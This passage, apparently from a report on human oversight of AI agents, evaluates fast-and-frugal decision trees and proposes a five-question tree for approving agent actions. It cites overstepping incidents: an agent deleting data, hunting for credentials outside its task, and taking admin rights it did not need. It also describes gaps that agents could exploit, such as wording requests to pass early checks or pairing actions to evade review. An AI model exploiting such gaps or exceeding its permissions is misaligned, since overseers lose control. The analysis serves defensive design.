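Phillips and colleagues ran a larger comparison on ten datasets. They built each tree from some of the cases and tested it on the rest. Each score below is the average of the shares of positive and negative cases classified correctly, so guessing scores 0.5. A random forest combines many large decision trees.

| Data | Fast-and-frugal tree | Logistic regression | Random forest |
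|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Room occupancy | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Hearing disorders | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| Yeast proteins | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Average of all ten | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

On average, the trees did as well as the other methods while using fewer than two pieces of information per case. But on the room occupancy data set they made about four times as many errors. That data set had by far the most cases, 17,895, and complex methods can probably make better use of a lot of data.

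Fast-and-frugal trees do well with little data because they have less room to fit chance patterns in it. In *Forecasting Postoperative Delirium in Older Adult Patients with Fast-and-Frugal Decision Trees*, logistic regression scored 0.80 on the patients used to build the models and 0.69 on new patients. The fast-and-frugal tree fell from 0.75 to 0.70, and a decision tree of unrestricted size fell from 0.84 to 0.66. The fast-and-frugal tree caught 70% of the new patients who developed delirium, compared with 63% for regression, but it also raised more false alarms.

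Woike and colleagues report less favourable results for trees from 11 sets of medical data. They compared trees with Naïve Bayes, which combines all the cues as if they were independent. In nine sets, the trees balanced misses and false alarms about as well as Naïve Bayes did. In the other two, most of the trees were clearly worse. Naïve Bayes also gave the highest percentage of correct answers overall, and the trees that took account of the base rate came closest.

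People also find these trees easier to use. Keller and colleagues asked 186 people, nearly all without military experience, to guard a simulated checkpoint and decide within seconds whether approaching vehicles were hostile. Each participant learned a fast-and-frugal tree, a full tree or a table of risks, all of which always gave the same answers. Participants applied the fast-and-frugal tree wrongly in about 10% of cases, compared with 13% for each of the other guides. In a later surprise test, they reproduced 98% of the fast-and-frugal tree's answers, compared with 91% for the full tree and 82% for the table. Since the guides were equally accurate, the experiment shows only that people can learn and apply such a tree more easily.

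The checkpoint tree classes any vehicle with more than one occupant as civilian without asking anything else, so an attacker who knew this could bring a passenger. An AI agent could similarly learn which descriptions get a request through early, so here too overseers should not rely on what the agent writes about its own request when they answer the questions.

### A tree for agent actions

The tree below is for requests that an agent's standing permissions neither allow nor forbid. A company can let an agent send ordinary receipts without asking and bar it from payroll entirely, and neither case needs an overseer to decide. For everything else, the overseer goes through five questions in order and stops at the first "yes", counting "don't know" as "no".

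| Question | If yes | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|
| Can someone undo it before harm spreads? | Let it run and check it while an undo is still possible | Pause further actions of this kind once the check is overdue |
| Would a limited version do? | Run only that version; the rest needs a new request | The rest does not run |
| Is waiting safe? | Hold it for someone who can judge it | It stays on hold until it expires |
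| Does a rule agreed in advance cover it? | Follow the rule | The rule still applies |
| Is someone able to judge it free in time? | That person decides by a stated deadline | Use the fallback |

If all five answers are "no", the system also uses the fallback, which is the state the company chose in advance as the least harmful for that system when nobody can judge. A rule, unlike a fallback, names a particular situation and the evidence for it. For example, "Disconnect a server if the network records show it sending customer data to an unknown address" is a rule, while "If in doubt, take the payroll server offline" is a fallback.

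Suppose that of 1,000 requests, 900 stop at the undo question, 60 at the limited version, 30 at waiting, 6 at a rule and 4 at the last question. The average request then needs 1.15 questions, most of which software can answer, and people have to decide on at most 34 requests before the action runs. But if the software wrongly marks one of the 100 irreversible actions as reversible, that action runs without anyone looking at it first.

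The answers also have to control what the agent can do. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the action remains possible, from a gate, which prevents the action. If an agent has its own database password, a "hold" on its request is only advisory because the agent can still access the database.

### Why these five questions

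The procedure starts with whether someone can undo the action because of the PocketOS case, where Railway's 48-hour hold would have made the agent's mistake minor if it had covered the deletion. The procedure includes the words "before harm spreads" because undoing a mistake after customers have acted on it leaves part of the harm in place. The company also needs to know who controls the undo. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems that one organisation governs from those that several share, in which no member can reach everything on its own. PocketOS, for example, could not restore the disaster copies without Railway's staff.

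Overseers have reason to look for a limited version of a proposed action. The Claude Code agent, for example, chose full administrative control when read-only access to billing records would have been enough. But the limit has to reduce the danger in question. The fire chief's order to go no further into the attic did not reduce the danger from the roof.

The overseer has to ask whether waiting is safe because, as Waymo's blackout shows, no single default suits both a coding job and a car in traffic. Waiting can also become unsafe after a request is put on hold, so the person or software that holds it should record the conditions that would make waiting unsafe. If any of those conditions occurs, the request moves on to the next question.

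The collision over Überlingen shows why overseers should agree on rules in advance, because two crews followed different authorities and had no time to settle which should prevail. The Patriot shootdowns show that a rule should also specify evidence from outside the system that raised the alarm, since a crew that fires whenever the display shows a missile provides no independent check.

The question about a person comes from Waymo's queue and Anthropic's study of permission prompts. An expert with 600 requests ahead of this one can't respond in time. Someone who is free but sees only one line of code may not be able to judge it. Anthropic's testers answered their prompts but still approved 86% of the dangerous commands. Whoever decides should see the evidence before the agent's recommendation and know what will happen at the deadline.

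### An email, a database and a server

An agent asks to email 40,000 customers about new prices that take effect next month. Nobody can undo an email that people have read, but a smaller mailing is enough to start with, so the agent first sends it to 400 customers. That group has about a 98% chance of including at least one affected customer if a faulty link affects one in 100, but only about a 4% chance if it affects one in 10,000. If the email could reveal personal data, even 400 customers is too many, and the first version should go to staff.

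The other 39,600 emails need a new request. The small trial has already happened, and waiting is safe because the prices don't change until next month. The request goes on hold until the person responsible for prices replies. If they don't, the emails stay unsent, and a reminder should go out well before the deadline.

Next, an agent asks at 10 am to correct the tax rate on 3,000 invoices in a live database. The company sends the invoices at 6 pm, and the database keeps the old rates. Someone can restore them before 6 pm, so the overseer lets the change run and has an accountant check a sample in the afternoon. If the accountant hasn't checked it by 5 pm, the company should hold the invoices.

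The same request at 5:55 pm gets a different answer, because nobody is likely to find a mistake in five minutes. Refusing is also risky, since the old rates may be wrong. It would be enough for the agent to hold those 3,000 invoices until the morning and leave the rates alone. The command to change the rates is identical in both cases, so software that sorted requests by the command alone would have treated them the same way.

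The third request comes at 3 am. A company's main web server seems to be sending customer records to an unknown address, and the agent asks to cut it off from the network. Staff could reconnect the server in a minute, but they could not recover the orders lost in the meantime. The agent has already tried a more limited step, blocking the unknown address, but the server switched to another one. Waiting is not safe because more records leave every minute.

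If the company has a rule for this situation, the system checks the raw network records and cuts the server off. Otherwise it calls the engineer on duty and gives them, say, five minutes to answer. If they do not, the system uses the fallback, which for this server should be disconnection. Suppose a full leak would cost $500,000, disconnecting would prevent it, and the outage would cost $5,000 in lost orders. By the expected-loss rule, disconnecting is better whenever the chance of a real intrusion is above 1%, so it would be better even if 98 of every 100 such alarms were false.

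The fallback would be different for a server that hospital staff rely on to monitor patients. A company also has to consider that an attacker may trigger false alarms to make it shut down its own servers. The company could let the system disconnect one server without approval and require a person to approve any more.

### Two requests that are safe only separately

The tree can lead to the wrong decision even if every answer along the way is true. Suppose one agent asks to delete an hour-old copy of a customer database to free up storage. The live database has not changed since, so someone could make the same copy again. In the same minute, another agent asks to rewrite the addresses in the live database. The hour-old copy still exists, so someone could restore the old addresses from it. Both requests get a "yes" at the undo question, but after both run, nobody can restore the old addresses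 if the new ones are wrong.

Adding questions to the end of the tree would not help, because neither request would reach them. The software could instead reserve any copy needed to undo an action until someone has checked that action. The request to delete the copy would then get a "no". Other combinations would still get through, such as one harmless step that collects customer data into a file and another that shares the file. To catch these, software has to check the combined effects of a whole task before they become permanent.

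### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to decide not to use the system, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop it "in a safe state". They must also be able to understand the system's limits and stay aware of automation bias.

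The tree meets only part of this. A hold lets an overseer disregard a proposal, and the undo question establishes whether the action can be reversed. But the tree covers actions only before they start, so the company needs a separate way to stop one that is already running. The words "safe state" matter because a half-finished database change can leave the data locked. The power to reverse an output is also of little use once customers have read the email.

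Article 14 does not require a person to approve every action, so it does not rule out letting reversible actions run first. It requires two people only when a system identifies somebody remotely from biometric data, such as a face. Nobody may act on that identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Policing, migration, border control and asylum are exempt where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law.

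A company could add a second signature to the tree for its most dangerous actions, but that would not make up for careless reading. If two people each catch 13.6% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, and their errors are independent, together they catch about 25%. Under the same assumption, two people who each catch 60% together catch 84%. Either pair will do worse if both people work from the same misleading summary.

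None of Article 14's requirements apply yet. Those for stand-alone high-risk systems were due on 2 August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, postponed them. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives the new dates:

| High-risk systems | Article 14 applies from |
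|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as lifts | 2 August 2028 |

Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* advises companies to use the extra time to prepare. Many agents in the cases, including PocketOS's coding agent, would probably not count as high-risk anyway, so their overseers cannot rely on the law to require a stop button.

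### Escalation in the Singapore Consensus

The companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes how companies and governments manage the risks of agents. Like the tree, it starts from the problem that people cannot approve every action in a long chain. It recommends reserving human decisions for points chosen by risk, reversibility and sensitivity.

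The companion report cites a framework from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority with four reasons to ask a person: high stakes, an irreversible action, unusual behaviour, or a limit the user has set. The tree covers irreversible actions, and a company can write its users' limits into the agent's permissions. But the tree lacks a question about unusual behaviour. When the PocketOS agent searched an unrelated file for another credential, it was only reading, so there was nothing to undo and the tree would have let it continue. A company should add a trigger that pauses an agent when it looks for credentials outside its task, before anyone asks the five questions.

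On the major platforms that the companion report describes, an agent pauses before a consequential action and resumes only after an explicit, recorded decision, so if nobody responds, it keeps waiting. That is the right default for the email and for most coding work, but in the case of the web server, it would let the records keep flowing until the engineer woke up. The report also describes more gradual responses, such as IBM's proposal to slow an agent's actions first, then isolate sensitive resources, and shut the agent down permanently only in critical cases. A company could use such steps as its limited versions and fallbacks.

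The companion report also favours relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable, which the tree does not include. A good record is useful evidence, but it takes a long record to rule out rare harm. If the possible loss is 1,000 times the benefit, the expected-loss rule allows a risk of about 0.1%. To be 95% confident that the risk is lower than that, a company would need a record of about 3,000 similar actions without harm, and someone would need to have been able to notice any harm that occurred. Jarmak recommends widening an agent's authority for one class of action at a time, without counting success in one class as evidence for another. So 3,000 harmless file edits would not justify letting the agent delete databases, and a company that switches to a new model should start the count again.
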